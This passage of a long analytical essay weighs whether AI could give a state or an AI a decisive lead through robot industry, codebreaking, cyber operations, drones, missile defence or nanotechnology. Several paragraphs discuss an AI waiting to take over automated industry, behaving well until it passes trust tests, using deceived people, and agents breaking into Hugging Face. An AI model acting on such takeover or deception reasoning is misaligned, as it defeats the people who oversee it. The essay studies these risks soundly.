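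The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire output of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would need many more gears. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

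Factories are the other constraint. Building a new one takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American carmaker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space.

Even so, ten million humanoids would be a large workforce. Binder assumes that a robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. On that assumption, one year's production could do the work of 40 million people, roughly three times as many as American manufacturers employ.

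Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. A superhuman engineer might design a robot that needs fewer reducers, so their figures may be too low for the leader imagined here. The figures still fit surprisingly well with Binder's model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation. In both, today's factories and suppliers determine how fast the industry grows for the first few years.

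### What if some work still needs people?

Binder answers this objection by arguing that automating most tasks frees people to do the rest. If people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow about twentyfold before it runs short of workers. By the same reasoning, it could grow only fourfold if a quarter of the work needed people.

Twentyfold growth is just over four doublings, which gives AI several more years to learn the remaining tasks. But the argument holds only if the freed workers can do those tasks in the meantime. A redundant truck driver can probably learn to fit cables in a factory. But if the remaining work is adjusting the machines that print computer chips, only a few thousand people may know how to do it, and training more could take years.

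In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti found that faster automation would make output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. This doesn't really contradict Binder, because they assume that automation spreads gradually from one task to the next, as it has in the past, while Binder starts from complete automation. Their numbers are therefore more credible than his to a reader who doubts that AI will soon learn to do nearly all physical work.

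### Factories designed for robots

Binder's first estimate keeps today's production methods, which suit human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster the economy could grow if engineers redesigned those methods using only known technology. Companies could do without offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since it makes little sense to design a machine to last thirty years in an economy that doubles every year. Robots would make labor cheap, so some older methods that used more workers and less machinery would become attractive again. For example, a steel mill built to 1947 methods might be more profitable than a modern one.

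Together these changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. The savings on offices are easy to believe, but the rest depend on engineering guesses about how flimsy a machine can be and still work.

Construction time limits such gains. If each unit of capital makes k units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes L years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies

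g = k·e^(−gL)

If the delay L is half a year and k is 1, output doubles every 11.8 months, compared with 8.3 months with no delay. When k is 10, it doubles every 3.1 months, compared with 25 days with no delay. With the half-year delay, making the machines ten times as productive therefore speeds up growth less than fourfold. As with training runs in AI research, the time each round takes matters more as everything else gets faster.

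### Copper, oil and permits

Mining is only about 1% of American output, so industry could bear much higher mining costs. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with only about 0.15%. At concentrations not far below that, the copper is inside ordinary rock, and extracting it may take hundreds of times as much energy. But if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much equipment, the economy's doubling time would lengthen by only about a week. Aluminium, which is very plentiful, can also replace copper in most wiring.

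Oil would run short much sooner, because building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader pointed out that this is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

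Permits could cause longer delays than geology. If new buildings waited an average of two years before coming into use, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 17, other obstacles aside. If a permit never came, Binder argues, the factories would move to a more permissive state or country because the profits would be enormous. Tom Davidson and William MacAskill take this further in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* by discussing whether an authoritarian country might lose the race to build advanced AI but win the race to build industry.

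### Is a fruit fly a good model of a factory?

Forethought uses fruit flies and rats to estimate how fast the most advanced machines could multiply, because both animals have brains and can respond to their surroundings in complicated ways. In good conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in days, and a population of rats in about six weeks. The estimate doesn't cover how long such machines would take to invent. An engineer who replied to the third part of Binder's series calculated that shrinking most factory equipment to a fifth of its size would cut the doubling time to about five weeks.

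But a fruit fly starts with rotting fruit, whose sugar and protein other organisms have already made, while a factory has to start with ore. Flies also make only more flies, whereas an industry has to produce everything from ball bearings to chips. Forethought treats days or weeks as the fastest that robots could multiply, but animal growth rates don't establish that limit either, because animals didn't evolve to build factories.

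Energy is a better test. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day needs ten days to repay its energy, which limits how fast an economy powered by such panels can grow. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that with current technology a solar-powered electricity industry would take about 1.6 years to reproduce itself. He then designs a flimsy system, meant to last one year instead of twenty-five, that would repay its energy in about ten days, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Once transport and the factories that make the system are also counted, the energy supply could double in between ten days and a month.

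This makes doubling times of weeks physically plausible, at least for energy. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder allows for decades of engineering advances. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels, so their production might not grow as fast.

### What could a leader build in six months, or in five years?

Within six months, a leader would have to rely mostly on existing factories, because even a fast Chinese project takes about that long to build a new one, and a Western project would hardly have begun. A lead within months would therefore have to come from software, a device needed only in small numbers, or something existing plants can make. Drones are the most likely physical product because they don't need specially built factories. Ukraine's producers started in small workshops. But a rival could convert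 its own workshops just as quickly.

Five years would allow much more, provided that AI can do nearly all physical work from the start. With the figures of 4.3 and 2.3 years above, energy output would be about two and a half times today's. Machinery and metals would have grown several times more, and there could be tens of millions of robots. A state that put this capacity into weapons could greatly outproduce a rival that had not automated. If AI learned to do physical work only in the third year, most of the growth would come after the five years.

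An AI acting on its own would find it very hard to build such an industry in secret, because mines, power stations and robot factories are large and easy to see. But it might not need to build one. If companies build millions of robots because they are profitable, and let AI control them, the AI could wait and then take over whatever industry people had automated by then.

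## Do societies and economies have to change first?

Societies would have to change a great deal before a leader could draw on a whole automated economy, but very little before a few laboratories could produce a new weapon. The best-known argument that change will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve.

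### Speed limits at every stage

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan split diffusion in two and listed what delays each stage.

| Stage | Example | Usual way to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
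| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps its users | A product has to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some mistakes are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

A product can do well in tests and still fail in use, as happened with a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the company that made it, found it accurate in its own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly picking up cases that doctors had already noticed.

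Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable AI has little power until someone connects it to a bank account, a factory or a weapon. In September 2025 they restated the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, they wrote, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore think that the speed of AI research matters much less than most people in this debate believe. (In a footnote they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.)

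The acceleration METR found at Anthropic doesn't refute them, because they predicted slow effects even from fast-improving models. They have to show that nobody can do much with such models until society has adapted.

### Why electric factories took forty years

Their main historical evidence is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). As History News Network retells it, a steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all moved at the same speed. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine.

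Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change how people worked. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. They also had to hire and train people differently, because the new layout gave workers more autonomy. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to David, and the share took about two decades to reach half.

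Part of this delay occurred because steam-powered factories that still made money were not worth demolishing. David noted that fast-growing industries, which were putting up new plants anyway, electrified sooner. The rest of the delay occurred because nobody knew the best factory layout until many firms had tried different ones. A leader that builds a new laboratory would not have to wait for an old one to wear out. It would still have to learn how to organise research around AI, but it could start before the rest of the economy had learned the same thing.

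Some critics doubted that electricity was a good comparison even for computers. David defended the comparison with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. The comparison may fit AI less well, because a person can ask a language model for help in ordinary words without first redesigning the office.

### Who uses AI in late 2026?

American figures for late 2026 look much more like slow diffusion than sudden transformation. About a quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of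 companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators of explosive growth and in July found no decisive evidence of a transformation. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) similarly found that many companies experiment with AI but fewer use it on a large scale.

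Surveys of AI use are easy to misread because "use" can mean many things. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures for doctors could both be right if the surveys counted different kinds of use.

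National averages are also a very poor guide to the organisations most likely to gain a lead, such as Anthropic, where AI's share of the research has been rising quickly. A company with 5,000 employees employs about one in 32,000 American workers. If it handed all of its research to AI, the change would be too small to detect in national figures from Gallup or the Census Bureau.

Adoption still matters to such a company because customers help to pay for its chips. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that developers must eventually justify the cost of training through sales. It quotes Amodei, who said that a company spending a trillion dollars a year on computing power would go bankrupt if demand arrived a year late. The IMF also warns that returns may soon level off if AI remains confined to the big cloud companies and specialised providers. Slow adoption could therefore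 stop a company's software feedback loop by cutting off its money, though a government could pay for the chips out of taxes.

### Trials, permits and votes

The law slows the use of AI most where a mistake could hurt someone. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the FDA's supervision of medical devices and to the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Institutions can also be slow to change for internal reasons. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

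These constraints would slow a drug company much more than a weapons laboratory. The AI Act exempts systems developed only for military purposes, national security or scientific research. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Their essay therefore provides good evidence about hospitals and offices but almost none about armies.

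Public resistance to data centres affects AI companies more directly. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

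A vote against a new data centre leaves existing ones running, so it would hardly affect a leader that needed only a few months on the chips it already had. It could matter more over several years, because extra chips need buildings and electricity. Developers can look for another town or country, but moving takes time, and moving abroad gives a foreign government some control over the company's chips.

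### Slowing AI on purpose

Other proposals would slow AI research itself. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

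A short wait in each round could slow growth considerably. In the earlier example, a developer's rounds last three months and each doubles its system's capability, so capability grows sixteenfold a year. Adding a 90-day wait to each round would cut that to fourfold, and a 60-day wait would cut it to about fivefold.

By 4 December 2026 Congress had passed no such rule. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals, and two of them show how hard it is to write a rule that works in time. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a rule about releases would not by itself stop a developer from using an unreleased model for its own research. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and in the projection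 by Chan and colleagues, AI research speeds up tenfold within about 17 months of full automation.

A government that wanted a lead for itself could also exempt its own projects from regulation. In November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Earlier that month, however, he had said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China.

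### Can a small group go first?

Diffusion determines when most people benefit from a technology, but a small group can use it much sooner. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission and years before anyone built a nuclear power station. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, roughly one American in a thousand, and most of them did not know what they were making.

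Narayanan and Kapoor write that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because the danger from a power station falls mainly on the country that builds it. A public backlash then held back nuclear power in many places. But the backlash against power stations did not stop governments from building thousands of warheads, which suggests that slow diffusion may not protect against a country with a military lead.

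The Manhattan Project depended on older technologies that had already spread. It used large chemical companies, skilled machinists and electricity from dams in the Tennessee Valley. A small group doesn't have to wait for its own invention to spread, but it still needs suppliers who can make the parts.

The AI Futures Project argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, rather than the cautious hospitals that Narayanan and Kapoor studied. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI developers in 2025. It admits that industry faces more barriers, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories.

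A military that buys AI still has to learn how to fight with it. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many had thicker armour. But the French army spread most of its tanks among the infantry, while Germany concentrated its own in armoured divisions, which it had been forming and training since 1935. Five years is short compared with the time factories took to electrify, but far too long for a lead that has to become decisive within months.

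An attacker may not need to reorganise anything to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who found them convincing on jobs but not on danger in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They argue that economic change will be slow because AI takes time to spread through organisations, but an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about attacks depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

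Binder thinks diffusion would only delay the transformation, even if it were economy-wide. He argues that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects such AI to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. This is plausible for office work, where an employer can give an AI a job right away, but less so for a factory that has to wait for robots.

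A few years could matter a lot in a contest between states. If automated industry doubles every year, a state that adopts it two years before an otherwise equal rival will have four times as much of it. Slow adoption might therefore help create a lead if one government overrides the objections of voters, unions and regulators and its rival does not.

### Safeguards outside the AI

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can stop a capable AI from becoming a powerful one. Operators can give each system access only to what its task requires, audit what it does, and install circuit breakers that shut it down when it crosses a safety limit. Other defences work against both human and AI attackers. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, can screen every request for dangerous sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give an AI access gradually, because they will want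 to see it do small jobs reliably before trusting it with large ones.

An AI that wanted power could behave well until it had passed those tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that better AI also helps people detect it. They may be right, but safeguards have already failed in milder cases, such as when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Companies may also skip the gradual trust-building. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after what the group describes as an untested update. The company withdrew it only briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this kind of worry with the history of self-driving cars. Waymo was careful and now leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This history is encouraging,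 but it covers only a handful of companies, and everyone can see a crash on a public street, whereas outsiders would not see a company giving an AI too much access to its own research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also depends on their prediction that AI will not greatly outperform people assisted by AI. They named forecasting and persuasion as tests. The best bots tied with professional forecasters in 2026, so the prediction has held so far for forecasting.

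A government seeking a lead would control most of these safeguards itself. It would decide how much access its AI had, and it would want the AI to be powerful. Its rivals would have to rely on their own defences, where slow diffusion helps the attacker. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, each of which has to find and repair its own weaknesses, while one hacking team can use a new technique on the day it works. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests of power grids, hospitals and schools, but they admit that governments have invested too little in such work.

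### Which leads would need a changed society?

How much social change a leader needs depends mainly on how many people and organisations have to cooperate.

| Kind of lead | Who has to adopt AI | Does society have to change first? |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | One AI company or state project | Hardly, though customers, investors or taxpayers have to pay for the chips |
| A cyberattack | The attacker | No |
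| A weapon needed only in small numbers | One laboratory and its suppliers | No, if the skilled workers and suppliers already exist |
| Armed forces rebuilt around AI | Officers, troops and arms makers | The armed forces do, but most other people do not |
| Outproducing every rival | Mines, power companies, builders and factories | Yes, although a determined government could force some of the change |
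| An AI's takeover of automated industry | Companies and governments across the economy | Yes, and people would have to make the change themselves |

Slow diffusion is an obstacle for an AI acting on its own, because it could take over few machines while people still run most factories, power stations and weapons. A few hired or deceived people could run a laboratory for it, but they could not run an economy. The obstacle weakens as companies and governments hand more of their work to AI, which they would do for their own reasons.

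## Which technologies could give a decisive lead, and how long would they take?

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people who debate the future of AI have thought hard about how capable it will become, but much less about how difficult any particular invention would be. Its example is Ajeya Cotra's forecast that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two of starting work. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI will far surpass human experts soon after it automates AI research, but is less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such spacecraft.

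Epoch AI wants a few people to work through specific technologies in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State some assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
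3. Estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The assumptions can describe a billion AIs no better than top human experts, rather than a superintelligence. If those AIs could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they would probably fail, people can at least argue about which extra abilities would let them succeed.

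Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of this kind, Binder's design for a solar power system that doubles within weeks. It also cites older technologies that were correctly worked out on paper first. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could travel in space, 41 years before one reached it. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples because they came true. They also show that a working machine can come long after a correct calculation, though 41 years overstates the time needed, because hardly anyone was building large rockets for much of that period. The German army hired Wernher von Braun in 1932, and one of its rockets reached space about twelve years later.

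A decisive lead also depends on whether the finished technology would let its holder overpower everyone else. An interstellar probe would not help defeat an army on Earth, although the power source that launched it might. The atomic bomb is the best historical case for both questions, because it took a huge effort to build and the United States had it to itself for four years.

### What the atomic bomb shows

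Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb 79 months later, on 16 July 1945. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project only in August 1942, so 44 of those months passed before the main effort began. Much of that time went on small experiments, committee meetings and doubts about whether a bomb was possible. An AI research system advising a willing government could probably have saved most of that time.

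The remaining 35 months would have been harder to shorten. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4% of the $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945, and theorists were a small part of its staff. Most of the other spending was on the uranium and plutonium plants. Engineers built several kinds of uranium plant at once because nobody knew which would work best, so better theory might have saved more money than time. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 200 days from the discovery of fission to a bomb, at ten times the historical pace, therefore depends on building the plants ten times as fast too.

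Theory answered some important questions about the atomic bomb, but it was wrong where nobody had made the measurements. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, correctly worked out that an aircraft could carry such a bomb, and their memorandum helped to start the British programme. But they had to guess how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so their estimate of how much the bomb would need was less than a fiftieth of the true figure.

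A worse surprise came in 1944, when the first plutonium from a reactor contained too much of an unstable isotope for the design that Los Alamos preferred. The laboratory had to switch to a much more difficult design. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of the problem a year earlier, but nobody could tell how bad it was without a sample from a reactor. The uranium bomb did not have this problem, and its designers were so confident that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test. Its date depended mainly on how fast the plants could produce uranium.

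The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The United States did not come close to dominating the world during its four-year monopoly, partly because it had so few bombs. It had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of senior officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but not to make the country surrender.

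American leaders also didn't want another war. A more ruthless government might have gained more from the atomic monopoly, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence about what an AI without such scruples would do, but better evidence that whoever develops a new weapon first needs many copies, and a way to deliver them, before a rival has its own.

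### Ranking the candidates

The table lists the technologies by how much physical work they need, from least to most. The times are rough judgements and assume an AI research system at least as good as top human experts, working for a state that already has good laboratories and factories.

| Technology | What thought and computing could do | What needs physical tests | Rough time | Decisive or merely harmful? |
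|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebreaking | Nearly everything | Nothing, unless the attack needs a quantum computer | Weeks to months, if a weakness exists | Harmful, and useful for other attacks |
| Cyber operations | Find flaws and rehearse on copies of the target's software | Attacks meant to damage machinery | Weeks to a year | Harmful, unless they also prevent retaliation |
| Mass-produced autonomous weapons | Control software and most of the design | Flight, jamming, storage and combat | Months to design, years to make enough | Possibly decisive against a state without nuclear weapons |
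| Missile defence | Tracking software and much of the design | Interceptions of realistic missiles | Several years | Decisive for a nuclear power, if it is nearly perfect |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Candidate designs and approximate simulations | Almost every step of construction | Unknown, probably years | Decisive, if it works as its supporters describe |

An AI acting on its own would need longer for anything that requires a laboratory or a factory.

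### Codebreaking

Modern cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Finding a weakness takes thought and computing, and a computer can usually check the result at once. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes a hypothetical team of six mathematicians who produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. It compares them with AI agents that could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

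At about 30 cents an attempt, the AI would be more cost-effective even if each attempt were three million times less likely to succeed. This comparison favors the AI too much if the thousand algorithms are variations on the same few ideas, but the events of 2026 suggest that the basic reasoning is right.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and no system in everyday use was at risk.

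Early in November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with human cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures and factor keys in RSA, one of the most widely used cryptographic systems, but only for old 1024-bit keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the computation fell 3.5-fold and that one forgery takes four billion requests. At a thousand requests a second, that would take about 46 days.

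Later that month Anthropic published a more surprising result about the lattice problems behind the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. An internal model had found a quantum algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly than expected as some of these problems get larger. As a simplified example, when n doubles from 256 to 512, an attack that takes 2^n steps goes from 2^256 steps to 2^512, while an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps goes from 2^64 to 2^81.

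The real algorithm has such large extra factors that it does not threaten the standards at their actual sizes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest keys would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2^118. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. The standards gain security from added components while n stays at 256, so an advantage that appears as n grows helps an attacker less than it might seem. The panel expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will make it practical.

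A more serious disclosure followed within a week. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed that unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the new standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how practical an attack would be. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior British cybersecurity official called the discovery new and valid and also saw no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the discovery affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main systems in use. Tsai (2026) collects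 the reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

Experiments caused hardly any delay in this work, and repairs take much longer than discoveries. The two companies found the weaknesses within months but expect to need until mid-2027 to replace their own systems, even in a hurry. American and British authorities had set a target of early 2031 for the wider change, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). A state that kept such a discovery secret could use it throughout that period, and also read messages that it had intercepted and stored years before. (The fact that two companies found weaknesses separately suggests that such a secret might not last.)

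Reading a rival's messages would not be enough to defeat it. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought that Allied codebreaking had shortened the Second World War by at least two years, but the Allies still needed armies to win it. Codebreaking could do more direct damage if it were used for cyberattacks, by forging the digital signatures that computers check before trusting a software update.

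### Cyber operations

Attackers can rehearse on a copy of the target's software and lose almost nothing if they fail, but attacks on machinery need some physical testing. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, reportedly tested it on real centrifuges of the same type. Stuxnet probably destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months, so the attack only delayed its enrichment programme.

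A much larger attack on electricity, communications and banking could cripple a country for weeks. Against a nuclear power this would not be decisive unless it also prevented retaliation, which is a very demanding requirement. If the rival has n warheads and the attack disables each one with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is

P = q^n

With 200 warheads and a 99% chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all of them is only about 13%. With 99.9%, it rises to 82%. An attack on a flaw shared by all the weapons would disable them all if it worked and leave the whole arsenal intact if it didn't.

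The attacker would also need good evidence that the method is 99.9% reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand tries, the attacker would have to test it about 3,000 times without a failure. That might take an afternoon on copies of ordinary software. But an attacker is unlikely to have an exact copy of a rival's nuclear command system, and testing on the real one could reveal the attack. An AI could reason about the likely design, perhaps very well, but the attack's success would still depend on parts of the system that the AI had never seen.

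This is less reassuring because the defender is slow too. Generous and his colleagues at Los Alamos point out that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and will not finish until 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI found a flaw in the arsenal, its owner might be unable to fix it in time. The researchers suggest keeping many different ways to retaliate, so that one flaw could not disable them all, but they admit that this could start an arms race. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but noted that any country with one would try to hide it.

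### Drones and interceptors

A state that wanted a decisive lead from autonomous weapons would have to make airframes, motors, batteries, sensors, chips and warheads in enormous numbers. Small drones fly only tens of kilometres, so the state would also need ships, aircraft or trucks to bring them within range. Then it would have to test whether the drones can navigate when the enemy jams their signals, tell a tank from a tractor in fog, and still work after a year in a warehouse.

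Most of these tests are short. An AI could write the control software and do most of the design in simulation. It could then correct the simulator with data from a few real flights, as the makers of the racing drone Swift did. Ten rounds of redesign at two weeks each would take about five months. Storage tests take longer, though heat can speed up some of the ageing.

The enemy's response is harder to test in advance. After Russia and Ukraine learned to jam each other's drones, both began to control some of them over optical fibres, which jamming does not affect. A good planner might have predicted this, because armies had used fibre-guided missiles before. But the planner would also have needed to know how soon fibre-guided drones would appear and in what numbers.

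Production would then take longer than design, since even in Denain and Rivière's surge, world drone output takes three years to reach 100–200 million a year. Large numbers don't guarantee victory either, as Russia and Ukraine each make more than a million drones a year and the front line has moved slowly. A leader with tens of millions of better drones might quickly defeat a country that had few of its own and no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear power could still threaten to retaliate.

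A nearly perfect missile defence would remove that threat and might let a nuclear power overpower everyone else. If a defence had three independent layers and each stopped 90% of the warheads that reached it, only one warhead in a thousand would get through, or one or two from an attack with 1,500. But the layers might not be independent, since a decoy that fools one set of sensors could fool the next.

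The existing record is far from that standard. Between 1999 and 2023, the main American defence against long-range missiles hit its target in about 12 of 21 tests. A better designer could greatly improve the interceptors, and a better-funded programme could test them every week instead of about once a year, but 3,000 tests would still take more than 57 years. An attacker might accept much weaker evidence, but would still need dozens of launches that rivals could watch from space, and those rivals would not reveal their best decoys until a war.

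### Harm without control

Biological weapons could cause a catastrophe without giving anyone control. That could easily meet Sotala's lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage". Developing them requires laboratory work that reasoning alone cannot replace. Using them is also risky, because a disease can spread back to the country that released it and a victim with nuclear weapons could retaliate. An AI can't fall ill, so it would have less reason to hold back once it no longer needed people, but until then the disease would kill workers who keep its power stations running.

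### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of tiny machines to build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. It would fit the definition of a decisive lead better than any other candidate. Starting with one machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about 80 doublings would produce a million tonnes of machines. If the number doubled every day, that would take less than three months.

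Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence could gain a decisive lead quickly, starting from the mail-order proteins he described in 2013. In his later version, the proteins build a simple factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. These spread around the world on the wind, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so refuting it would rule out this route but would not show that people are safe.

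Scientists have argued about such machines for decades. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out detailed designs in a 1991 thesis. In 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. Smalley argued that these fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had not proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain machines that assemble molecules.

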